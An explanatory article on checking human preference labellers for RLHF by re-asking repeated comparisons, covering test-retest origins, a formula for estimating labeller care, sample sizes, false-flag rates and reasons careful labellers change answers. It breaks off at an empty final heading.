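# Self-consistency monitoring of human preference labels: how re-asking a question tests a labeller, and where the test fails

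## What is self-consistency monitoring?

Self-consistency monitoring is a way to check the work of people whom AI companies pay to judge answers. The company shows each person some questions twice, without telling them, and counts how often the two judgements match. The reasoning is that someone who often contradicts themselves was probably not reading the answers.

A labeller (many papers say "annotator") reads two AI answers to a prompt and picks the one she prefers. Suppose the prompt asks how to tell a landlord about moving out early. One answer is a short letter, ready to send, and the other explains notice periods before giving a letter. She picks the short letter. Some hours and 150 prompts later, she sees the same prompt and answers again. The company records a match if she makes the same choice and a mismatch if she doesn't. After enough mismatches, she may lose a bonus or her job.

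In each comparison, a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Her recorded choice is a preference label. A repeat is a comparison that the same labeller sees again. Her self-agreement rate is the share of repeats on which she picks the same answer both times.

Companies want these labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The labels are usually used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which doubts whether such labels always record real preferences, describes RLHF in three steps. Labellers compare pairs of answers. A reward model, a separate model that scores answers, learns to predict which ones they pick. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A later method, direct preference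 optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The difference hardly matters for checking labellers, because under either method a label picked at random counts as much in training as one picked after five minutes of reading, unless somebody intervenes.

Some developers now rely more on rewards that a program can verify, for example by checking that code runs, and on labels from other models. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may make human feedback less central, but they point out that it remains central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

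### Why the labels are hard to check

Carelessness is hard to detect by comparing a labeller's answers with the right ones, because the right answer is not available for every item. If it were, nobody would need to collect labels, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) remarks. Preferences are even harder to check, because often no single right answer exists. For example, a tenant in a hurry wants the letter, while one who fears losing a deposit wants the notice periods. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term *human label variation* for such differences, where people really disagree or two views are both plausible, and argues for keeping them in the data. So when four colleagues outvote a labeller, she may be careless, or she may be the only one of the five who has ever rented a flat.

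Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on label quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and identified five causes of a label that looks wrong. The labeller may have ignored the instructions. The instructions may be too vague to settle the case, or the item may not contain enough information. The judgement may depend on the labeller's own values. Or the label may come from the wrong sort of labeller, as when an AI system answers a question meant to find out what humans prefer. All five can produce the same symptom. Carelessness can explain ignored instructions and cheating can explain an AI-written label, but vague instructions and differing values don't involve misconduct. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers often treated every case of low agreement as labeller error and responded by rejecting, and not paying, large numbers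 of people, which doesn't improve the data if the instructions were at fault.

The company also cannot judge a labeller by how the trained model turns out. Training combines each labeller's choices with those of many others, and often with labels produced by AI systems. If the model is worse than hoped, the company cannot tell from its behaviour which labeller clicked without reading.

Companies and research teams therefore rely on other checks. In an expert audit, a trusted person labels some of the same comparisons and the company compares the two sets of labels. Test questions, also called gold or golden questions, are comparisons with an agreed answer that the company hides among the ordinary work. Agreement between labellers is how often different people give the same label to the same comparison. All of these checks compare a labeller's choices with somebody else's, and Harvey and colleagues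 caution that agreement between people is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference. Self-consistency monitoring instead asks a labeller the same question more than once and compares her answers.

### The procedure

Suppose a labeller has N comparisons to do this week. The company picks n of them at random and puts each into her queue a second time, so she labels N + n items in all. The software then calculates her self-agreement rate, which is the fraction of the n repeated comparisons on which her two choices match. The company concludes that she judges with care if this rate reaches a threshold it chose beforehand, and that she does not if the rate is lower.

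In an invented example, a labeller is given 1,000 comparisons and the company repeats 50 of them, so she labels 1,050 in total. She gives the same answer both times on 44 of the 50, or 88%, and passes the company's threshold of 85%. With 42 matches, or 84%, she would have failed. The company pays for 50 extra labels but doesn't need an expert or an answer key.

The random draw matters because nearly everybody would look consistent if the company repeated only easy comparisons, and careless if it repeated only close calls. Somebody who picks between two answers by tossing a coin will still match her earlier choice about half the time, so a score of 88% should be compared with 50%, not with zero.

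*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this check with human raters who scored pairs of AI answers for similarity on a five-point scale, a task related to preference labelling but not the same. The researchers showed the raters some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the two answers reversed. They also included pairs of identical answers as test questions and measured agreement between raters. That agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet the study reports high stability when the same rater saw the same pair again.

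Re-asking is useful when raters differ from one another but each holds to their own view, as they did here. A check based only on agreement between raters could have wrongly flagged some of them as bad workers. The gap between raters was not huge, though, since two raters' scores for meaning were within one point of each other in 81.5% of cases.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists were repeating measurements long before anyone trained a language model. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* traces the theory of test reliability to the early twentieth century, and in particular to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for errors in the underlying measurements. Spearman (1910) later explained the idea behind this correction, which is that the discrepancies between successive measurements reveal the size of the "accidental"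 errors in them. This requires no outside standard. If a ruler gives three different lengths for the same table, you can learn something about the ruler, or the person using it, from the spread among them.

This is now called test-retest reliability. The term was in print by 1945, when Guttman published *A basis for analyzing test-retest reliability*. *Test-retest reliability*, an entry on the stroke rehabilitation website Strokengine, defines it as giving individuals the same scale on two occasions and assessing the two scores for consistency.

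Survey researchers also re-asked questions about opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues recount the best-known case, political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 study, which found that people's answers to the same questions at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues. Asked again months later, many respondents answered more or less at random. Converse thought they had no settled opinion and had given an answer anyway. A closer precedent in personality testing is the group booklet form of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that contains some of its items twice. Testers use the number of inconsistent pairs, called the TR Index, as information about how the person approached the test.

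These precedents explain a mismatch in different ways. Spearman attributed it to the measurement and Converse to the lack of an opinion, while under the TR Index it reflects the behaviour of the person filling in the form. A company that docks a labeller's pay over her mismatches has adopted the third explanation. But a mismatch looks the same under all three, so the company cannot determine which is correct from the count alone.

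The method is old but rare in research on language technology. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the field's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that report whether labellers agree with themselves. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation. They acknowledge that many of the 80,000 have no use for such a figure, but 56 is still very few. Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology report it frequently. One of the people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed seemed not to have heard of the method: "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Another called it low-hanging fruit. Both the archive search and the interviews cover researchers, and commercial labelling operations may well use the method more often.

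### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, because it gives the same reading each time, but it is not valid, because the reading is wrong. Harvey and colleagues draw this distinction by asking whether a measurement can be repeated and whether it is correct. The self-agreement rate bears on the first question.

A labeller who misreads the task the same way every time is like a scale that is always off by two kilos. Suppose the instructions ask for the more *helpful* answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three labellers who take this to mean, respectively, informative, emotionally supportive, and practical enough to act on. All three could be sincere and careful, and match their own earlier choices on every repeat, while at least two of them measure something other than what the company intended. Re-asking won't reveal this, just as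 stepping on the scale again won't reveal that it is off. Finding the scale's error takes a known weight, and finding the labellers' takes a different kind of inquiry, such as interviewing them about how they understood the word.

Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones. If a scale shows 70 kilos and then 76 ten seconds later, at least one reading must be wrong, and you can know this without knowing your weight. Self-consistency monitoring is appealing for the same reason when questions have no right answers. The analogy is imperfect because a labeller can change her mind between answers.

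### What the check assumes

To get from "she contradicted herself" to "she was careless", and from "she matched" to "she was careful", the company has to assume five things:

- A careful labeller's preference stays the same from one viewing to the next.
- A careless labeller picks at random, so that her choices match only by luck.
- The labeller does not recognise the repeat.
- She gives the second viewing as much care as the first.
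- Nobody is faking consistency, whether with notes, a fixed rule or a machine.

According to Strokengine, the test-retest method suits only things known to be stable over the interval between tests. Real fluctuation makes a measure look less reliable than it is, and practice can make it look more reliable. Changing tastes therefore make careful labellers look careless, while a labeller who remembers her earlier click and repeats it scores a match without judging the question again. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, fifteen give too little information to work out how long the labellers waited between viewings. In most of the others, the second viewing came in the same session as the first, so some of the self-agreement in that literature is presumably just memory.

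To avoid the biases of re-asking, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a consistency test that needs no repeated questions. The test checks whether a labeller who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C, as she should if her choices are consistent. She never sees the same pair twice, so she has no earlier choice on that pair to remember. The test requires the same answer to appear in more than one comparison, so it can't be used on a queue of unrelated prompts with two answers each.

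The assumption about faking is less safe now that any labeller can paste a comparison into a chatbot. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared how one expert reader and three families of language models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story. When the reader repeated the task months later, the segment boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed in every myth. The reader's labels tended to follow the same sequence both times but shifted by one step, while the models' labels did not shift between runs. Shvets suggests using this difference to test for contamination, since supposedly human labels that are as stable as the boundaries and do not shift between runs look like a model's. One reader and three myths are weak evidence for a general rule, and labelling myths is very different from choosing between two letters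 to a landlord. But if something similar holds for preference labels, a self-agreement rate close to 100% would be a reason to look more closely at a labeller, and a company that pays bonuses for the highest rates would be paying some of them to people who had used a chatbot.

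## How does self-agreement measure care?

Some matches are luck, so a self-agreement rate of 88% doesn't mean a labeller read 88% of the comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that estimates from this rate how often she was careful. The formula uses two quantities.

The commitment level, η (eta), is the probability that a labeller judges a comparison carefully instead of choosing at random. A labeller with η = 0.8 chooses at random on a fifth of her comparisons, on average.

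The residual disagreement, δ (delta), allows for changes of mind. It is twice the probability that a fully careful labeller's two choices differ, so someone who reverses one careful choice in a hundred has δ = 0.02. The doubling is a convenience that makes δ = 0 mean perfect stability and δ = 1 mean agreement no better than a coin flip's, even when the labeller reads carefully.

### From matches to an estimate

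Suppose a labeller with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.02 sees 1,000 comparisons twice. She judges 800 of them with care and makes the same choice again on 99% of those, which gives 792 matches. On the other 200 she clicks at random and matches about 100 times by chance. Her self-agreement rate is therefore about 89.2%.

The same reasoning works for any η and δ:

P(match) = η × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) × 1/2

This simplifies to:

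P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Luck alone gives a rate of one half, and care can add at most another half. To work backwards from an observed rate, the company doubles it, subtracts 1 and divides by 1 − δ:

estimated η = (2 × self-agreement rate − 1) / (1 − δ)

For the labeller above, this gives (2 × 0.892 − 1)/0.98 = 0.8, the correct value. For the labeller in the earlier invented example, who matched on 44 of 50 repeats, it gives 0.76/0.98, or about 0.78. The estimate can fall outside the possible range. For example, 50 matches out of 50 would give 1.02, which a company would treat as 1.

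Liu and colleagues assume that η is the same for every comparison, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If δ varies because a labeller is firmer about some comparisons than others, the formula still works with her average δ, provided she doesn't skip hard comparisons more often than easy ones. A labeller who reads short answers and clicks at random on long ones may well break that condition.

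### How precise is the estimate?

With only fifty repeats, chance has a large effect on the estimate. The standard error of the 0.78 is about 0.09, so the labeller's real commitment level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95. In the same example, a labeller with 42 matches failed the company's threshold. Her estimate is 0.69, less than one standard error below that of the labeller who passed.

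A cleverer formula wouldn't help much. Liu and colleagues prove that, whatever method the company uses to turn n matches and mismatches into an estimate of η, there are labellers for whom its average error is at least of the order of

1 / ((1 − δ)√n)

"Of the order of" leaves out a constant, so the bound describes how the error shrinks but not how large it is in a given case. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many repeats. Because of the 1 − δ, each repeat is less informative when careful labellers are unstable. If careful labellers contradict themselves half as often as coin-tossers do, δ is 0.5, and the company needs four times as many repeats for the same guarantee as it would if they were perfectly stable.

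It's also a lower limit on the error, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. It doesn't include error from using the wrong δ in the formula.

For the actual size of the error, the paper's expression for the information in a single repeat leads to this standard error:

√(1 − η²(1 − δ)²) / ((1 − δ)√n)

With 50 repeats and δ = 0.02, the standard error is about 0.05 for a labeller with η = 0.95 and about 0.14 for a coin-tosser. With δ = 0.64, it rises to 0.37 for the labeller with η = 0.95. An estimate with that much error is nearly worthless on a scale from 0 to 1.

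### Care and stability are tangled together

The main weakness is that η and δ appear in the formula only as the product η(1 − δ), so repeats reveal only that product, not the separate values of η and δ.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found a self-agreement rate of 68% when ten people judged pairs of AI answers again after three days. Doubling 0.68 and subtracting 1 gives a product of 0.36. A labeller who reads every comparison with δ = 0.64 would produce that rate. So would a perfectly stable labeller who is careful only 36% of the time and clicks at random on the rest, and so would one with η = 0.6 and δ = 0.4. A company would presumably want to keep the labeller who reads everything and drop the one who reads about a third of the comparisons, but their self-agreement rates are the same. More repeats would make the estimate of 0.36 more precise without distinguishing between them.

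A careful labeller can easily have a δ of 0.64. Suppose she always reads both answers and would pick one of them four times out of five. She picks that answer on both viewings with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the other answer on both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so her choices match 68% of the time.

Whether real labellers are like this depends on where disagreement comes from. Liu and colleagues estimate how the population would split on the comparisons in several public datasets, and their estimates for most comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF are close to an even split. An even split could mean that half the people firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other. Each person would then answer consistently, and δ would be near 0. But if everybody is undecided, δ would be near 1 and re-asking would reveal almost nothing about care. Liu and colleagues take the first view, and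 argue that δ should be reasonably small for a committed labeller. That's plausible for comparisons that depend on values or taste, but less so for two nearly identical answers.

Their main calibration uses δ = 0.02, so a fully careful labeller matches her earlier choice 99% of the time. They chose 0.02 as a benchmark and did not measure it. They also try values from 0 to 0.20, and at 0.20 a fully careful labeller still matches 90% of the time. The measured rate of 68% is far below that, so either those ten people were often careless, or δ was much higher than any value they tried, or both.

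High self-agreement rates are less ambiguous. Since 1 − δ is never more than 1, η must be at least twice the rate minus 1. A true rate of 98% implies that η is at least 0.96, while a rate of 68% implies only that η is between 0.36 and 1. The bound assumes that careless labellers choose at random, so it fails on exact repeats if a careless labeller always clicks on the left-hand answer.

### What could separate them?

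To separate η from δ, the company needs information beyond the labeller's own matches. It can measure δ on people it already trusts, such as staff who label under supervision. Suppose these people match their earlier choices on 90% of repeats. If they were careful throughout, then 1 − δ/2 = 0.9, so δ = 0.20.

This raises the estimated η for the labeller with 44 matches out of 50 from 0.78, with δ = 0.02, to 0.76/0.80 = 0.95, with δ = 0.20. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a company wants η = 0.95 and penalises labellers at 0.80 or below. With the same 44 matches, she would either meet the target exactly or be penalised, depending on δ, which the company measured on other people.

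The method assumes that careful ordinary labellers are as stable as careful trusted ones. Staff who know the instructions by heart may have firmer habits, which would make δ too low and make everyone else seem more careless than they are. If the trusted people are themselves careful only 95% of the time, the company measures care relative to theirs, which may be good enough. The trusted people also need to label similar comparisons after a similar delay, because a δ measured on easy comparisons doesn't apply to hard ones.

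Few research projects have such a figure, because few re-ask questions at all, and the figure may not stay accurate. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues in an interview that, as you label, "your understanding of the construct will change". If so, a δ from the first week of a project may be wrong by the sixth.

The difficulty of the comparisons on which a labeller contradicts herself is also evidence of how careful she is. A careful labeller should contradict herself mostly on close calls, while one who clicks at random should do so as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones. On comparisons so clear that any careful person would give the same answer each time, δ is close to 0 and the self-agreement rate measures η almost directly. But somebody has to decide which comparisons are clear, and the company turned to re-asking because it had no answer key.

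Showing the comparison a third time doesn't by itself help the company tell a careless labeller from a careful but undecided one. With only two answers to choose from, three choices are either all the same or split two against one, and a split always contains exactly two mismatched pairs out of three. If the order of the viewings makes no difference, the share of comparisons that split is therefore always one and a half times the mismatch rate for pairs, whichever kind of labeller she is.

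Survey researchers use a third interview to separate random error from real changes of opinion. This requires an assumption about how opinions change, and *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that minor departures from the usual assumption can badly bias the result. The estimates can also vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when opinions are unstable. Even a perfect separation of error from change wouldn't let the company distinguish a labeller who clicked at random from one who really couldn't decide, since both would count as random error.

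### How many repeats does it take?

A company that is willing to assume a δ can work out how many repeats it needs. It has to choose which two commitment levels it wants to tell apart, and how often it will accept passing a careless labeller or failing a careful one. The figures below allow 5% for each mistake. They are calculated from the formula and don't appear in Liu and colleagues' paper.

Factories solved the same problem long ago for inspecting batches of goods. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's engineering handbook, explains how to choose a sample size and a maximum number of defects so that an inspector accepts most good batches and rejects most bad ones. No direct formula gives these two numbers, so one tries different pairs until both error rates are low enough. When the test is of a labeller, a mismatch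 between repeated answers counts as a defect.

A few repeats are enough to catch someone who tosses a coin on everything. Suppose δ = 0.02 and the company shows eight repeats with a pass mark of seven. Eight coin tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes, of which one gives eight matches and eight give seven, so the coin-tosser passes with probability 9/256, or 3.5%. A careful labeller with η = 0.95 matches each time with probability 1/2 + 0.95 × 0.98/2 = 0.9655. She gets all eight with probability 75.5% and exactly seven with probability 21.6%, so she fails 2.9% of the time. Seven repeats would not keep both error rates this low. With a pass mark of seven the careful labeller fails 22% of the time, and with a pass mark of six the coin-tosser passes 6% of the time.

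It's much harder to tell η = 0.80 from η = 0.95, because their match probabilities are 0.892 and 0.9655. For larger numbers like these there is a shortcut, which replaces the exact binomial probabilities with a normal curve, as NIST's *Sample sizes required* does for testing the proportion of defective items. If p₀ and p₁ are the match probabilities of the less careful and the more careful labeller, the number of repeats is approximately

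n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 5% of the time. With 0.892 and 0.9655, the formula gives 122 repeats. The exact calculation gives 131, with a pass mark of 123.

| Labellers to tell apart | δ | Match probabilities | Repeats, by the shortcut | Repeats, by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 and η = 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.500 and 0.966 | 6 | 8 (pass mark 7) |
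| η = 0.80 and η = 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.892 and 0.966 | 122 | 131 (pass mark 123) |
| η = 0 and η = 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.500 and 0.671 | 88 | 91 (pass mark 54) |
| η = 0.80 and η = 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.644 and 0.671 | 3,341 | slightly more |

The lower half of the table shows the same calculation with δ = 0.64, the value that would make a self-agreement rate of 68% consistent with full care. Catching a coin-tosser now takes about 90 repeats instead of eight, and telling 0.80 from 0.95 takes 3,341 instead of 131. A company that repeats 50 comparisons a week would collect 131 repeats within three weeks, but it would need 67 weeks to collect 3,341, and the labeller may have left by then.

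Raising δ from 0.02 to 0.64 multiplies the number of repeats needed for that comparison by about 27. The gap between the two match probabilities shrinks to roughly a third of its size, which accounts for a factor of about 7. The rest comes from noise, because a labeller's score varies much more from one batch of repeats to the next when she matches 67% of the time than when she matches 97% of the time.

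The check is good at finding labellers who don't read at all, at least if careful labellers give fairly stable answers. But grading labellers who mostly read takes over a hundred repeats per labeller under favourable assumptions, and is hopeless under unfavourable ones.

### If attention comes and goes

In Liu and colleagues' model, a labeller is either careful both times she sees a comparison or careless both times. That makes sense if the comparison itself puts her off, for instance because both answers are long and technical. It makes less sense if she is tired at one viewing and rested at the other. Suppose instead that her attention at each viewing is independent, so that reading a comparison the first time makes her no more likely to read it the second time. The following calculation covers this case, which Liu and colleagues don't work out.

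She is careful on both viewings with probability η × η. If she is careless on either, one of her two choices is random and they match half the time. The formula becomes

P(match) = 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2

A company that still uses the original formula will get η² where it expected η. It will estimate 0.64 for a labeller whose η is 0.8, and 0.79 for one whose η is 0.89, which puts the second labeller in the penalty zone. The pass mark of 123 out of 131, which was supposed to fail a labeller with η = 0.95 about 4% of the time, will fail her about 35% of the time.

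The ranking of the labellers doesn't change, because a higher η also has a higher square. A company that only wants to find its least careful labellers can ignore the difference, but one that penalises people whose η is below a fixed threshold cannot. If it knows that attention is drawn afresh each time a question is asked, it can take the square root of its estimate to get η. It would also need fewer repeats, about 64 instead of 122 by the shortcut, because squaring widens the gap between 0.80 and 0.95. Real labellers are probably somewhere in between, tired on some days and bored by some topics, and the mixture can't be worked out from the self-agreement rate alone.

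Perreault and Leigh used the same squaring in 1989, when they proposed an index of reliability for marketing research. In their index, two judges each make a reliable judgement with some probability, and the square of that probability is the share of items on which both are reliable and agree. *The Perreault-Leigh Agreement Coefficient is Problematic* (2014), a blog post, objects that two reliable judgements need not pick the same category, and that if they must, the judgements are no longer independent. The objection is fair, because the formula leaves this point unstated. The calculation above treats only the labeller's attention as independent between viewings. Whether two careful choices match is a separate assumption, which δ makes explicit.

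### How many of the flagged labellers are innocent?

When most labellers are careful, even a test with a 5% error rate can wrongly flag many of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 labellers, of whom 50 toss coins and 950 are careful, and its test misses 5% of the coin-tossers and wrongly flags 5% of the careful labellers. (This example, too, is a new calculation.) On average, the test flags 47.5 coin-tossers and 47.5 careful labellers, so about half of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

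The proportion of flagged labellers who are innocent depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 10 of the 1,000 toss coins, it is about 84%, and if 200 do, it is about 17%. A company doesn't usually know how many of its labellers cheat.

If a single failure is enough for a penalty, repeating the test every week makes careful labellers more likely to be penalised. A careful labeller with a 5% chance of failing each week has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year.

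A second test for those who fail the first is a cheap way to flag fewer careful labellers by mistake. If the company flags only labellers who fail both, it catches about 45 of the 50 coin-tossers and flags two or three of the 950 careful labellers, so only about 5% of those flagged are careful. But this works only when the careful labellers failed through bad luck. Suppose the company assumes δ = 0.02 and a fully careful labeller really has δ = 0.20. She matches her earlier answer 90% of the time and will fail the test with 131 repeats about nine times out of ten, so she will probably fail the second test as well.

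Labellers don't divide neatly into coin-tossers and careful people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a dataset called PluriHarms to compare how much each person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they would vary at random. Most people were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad labellers. This measure differs from showing people the identical comparison twice, but if care varies in a similar way, many of the flagged labellers will be neither cheating nor especially careful. A labeller with η = 0.88, for example, has slightly less than an even chance of passing the test with 131 repeats, which the company designed to separate 0.80 from 0.95.

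## Why do careful labellers contradict themselves?

In their main calibration, Liu and colleagues assume that a fully careful labeller reverses one choice in a hundred. Researchers who asked people hard questions more than once found far more reversals, and inattention explains only some of them. Others happen because the choice was close, because people thought again and changed their minds, or because they had no preference in the first place.

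### How often do people change their answers?

The measurement closest to ordinary preference labelling comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of chatbots that remember things about their users. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and only one answer in each pair could draw on their personal details. A language model had selected pairs that differed substantially. Participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer on 51 (68%).

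With only 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 77%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the repeats as independent, and one very indecisive person among the ten would affect several of them.

People who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again on 34 of 46 repeats (73.9%), and people who had called it "slightly better" did so on 17 of 29 (58.6%). Strong preferences are probably more stable than weak ones, but these numbers don't establish it, because a gap this large would turn up about one time in six even if strength made no difference. The researchers relied on it anyway and tested their reward model only on comparisons labelled "much better".

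The 68% agreement rate counts "about the same" as a mismatch. All 75 comparisons had a winner the first time, but people could choose this middle option on the second viewing, so the 24 mismatches may include people who had lost their preference as well as people who had switched sides. About 18% of the judgements that the study kept are ties. If ties were as common in the second session, they would account for 13 or 14 of the mismatches, and people who chose a side both times would have chosen the same side about 83% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because everyone had started with a preference, which should make ties less common. The middle option also lowers chance agreement from 50% to 40%, because only two of the five options are on the labeller's earlier side. The formula for two options therefore fits this study only roughly.

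In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons. Six of the comparisons recurred across sessions. In the second of two experiments, each of the six appeared twice per session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise. On three of the six, almost everyone chose the same patient. The other three were controversial, and the most evenly balanced one split the choices 53% to 47%.

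The paper reports how often each person gave their usual answer. The 52 people in the second experiment did so at least 99% of the time on the easy comparisons, and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. These figures are higher than self-agreement rates, which measure how often two of a person's answers to the same question match. Suppose somebody chooses patient A in eight sessions out of ten. She gives her usual answer 80% of the time, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of sessions match (64%).

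The published averages and standard deviations are enough to convert one measure into the other. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a self-agreement rate of 98% to 99% on the easy comparisons and about 80% on the controversial ones. If everybody was careful, δ was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the easy comparisons and about 0.4 on the controversial ones. So Liu and colleagues' value of 0.02 is about right when nearly everyone agrees, but about twenty times too low when people are divided.

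In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so less often when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient than when the comparison involved more trade-offs. These rates correspond to self-agreement of roughly 90% on the easiest comparison and between 60% and 80% on the hardest.

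Labellers aren't necessarily more consistent on tasks that are supposed to have right answers. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, and the workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The rate was 74.4% for whether a text was offensive and 72.6% for whether one sentence follows from another, although the second question sounds more like a matter of logic than of opinion. The researchers chose these texts because earlier labellers had disagreed on them, so ordinary texts would presumably give higher rates. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech, found a similar rate of 74.5%.

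There are few other figures to compare with these. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) remark in *Rating Roulette*, a study of AI systems as judges, that existing benchmarks include no data on whether their human labellers agreed with themselves. For pairs of AI answers, the main evidence still comes from ten people and 75 comparisons.

### Close calls

A labeller can read both answers with great care and still find little to choose between them. The earlier calculation for somebody who picks one answer four times out of five works for any probability p of picking answer A, as long as her second choice doesn't depend on her first. The chance of two As plus the chance of two Bs gives the probability that her choices match:

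p² + (1 − p)²

They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and δ is twice that:

δ = 4p(1 − p)

| Probability of picking A each time (p) | Self-agreement rate | δ | Difference in Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 52% | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 58% | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 68% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.19 | 2.9 |
| 0.995 | 99% | 0.02 | 5.3 |

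The self-agreement rate rises slowly at first as a labeller's preference gets stronger. A labeller who picks answer A seven times out of ten has a real preference, but she would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. To reach the 99% self-agreement that Liu and colleagues assume, she would have to pick the same answer 995 times out of 1,000.

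The last column of the table comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers commonly use to train reward models. It belongs to a family called random utility models. In these, an answer's appeal to a labeller has a fixed part and a part that varies from one viewing to the next, perhaps because she notices a different sentence first or is in a worse mood. She picks whichever answer appeals to her more at that moment. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that she picks A depends only on the difference d between the fixed parts:

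p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the two answers have equal scores, d is 0 and the labeller is equally likely to choose either. As d grows, p approaches 1 but never reaches it. If this model describes each labeller, she will sometimes contradict herself, most often when the scores are close. A company that trains its reward model this way and then penalises labellers for mismatches on close calls is punishing them for behaving as its own model predicts.

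A reward model usually learns from many people, though, so a p of 0.8 may mean that 80% of them firmly prefer one answer rather than that individuals are undecided. Asking each person the same question twice helps to distinguish these cases.

On the comparison in the kidney data that split the choices 53% to 47%, people would have matched their own earlier choices only about half the time if they had all been equally undecided, and always if they had all been firm. The actual rate was about 80%. Most of the division was therefore between people who leaned different ways, but many of them were not very firm. So an evenly divided population doesn't necessarily make re-asking useless. But people may have firmer views on who deserves a kidney than on which of two emails to a landlord reads better.

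Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people are less stable when two patients seem nearly equal to them. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and used those weights to calculate that participant's score for each patient. On the controversial comparisons, people were more stable when their own scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

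People had little trouble weighing many details when most of them favoured the same option. In one of the easy comparisons, the options differed on all five characteristics, as they did in the controversial ones, and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time. So people probably don't contradict themselves on controversial comparisons just because they lose track of the details.

A subtler problem is circularity. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's choices, including those on the repeated comparisons. If someone kept switching on a repeated comparison, the estimated weights would tend to give its two patients closer scores. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from the other comparisons. They again found that people were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, so the relationship doesn't seem to be an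 artefact of the method.

A mismatch on a close call isn't necessarily bad for the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about preference labels, accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. If the company asked such a labeller many times, she would pick A about three times as often as B, which accurately describes her view. If she always picked A because she remembered her first answer, she would seem more reliable, but her labels would make a mild preference look like a strong one.

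The formula also shows that a reward model can predict a labeller's choices more often than she repeats them. A labeller who picks A 85% of the time matches herself only about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 85% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching people's own consistency of 73.9%, but there may be more room for improvement than this comparison suggests. The limit would be as low as 74% only if the labeller were perfectly firm on some comparisons and completely undecided on the rest. Real labellers are probably somewhere between these two cases, so the limit is probably between 74% and 85%, ignoring ties.

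### Second thoughts

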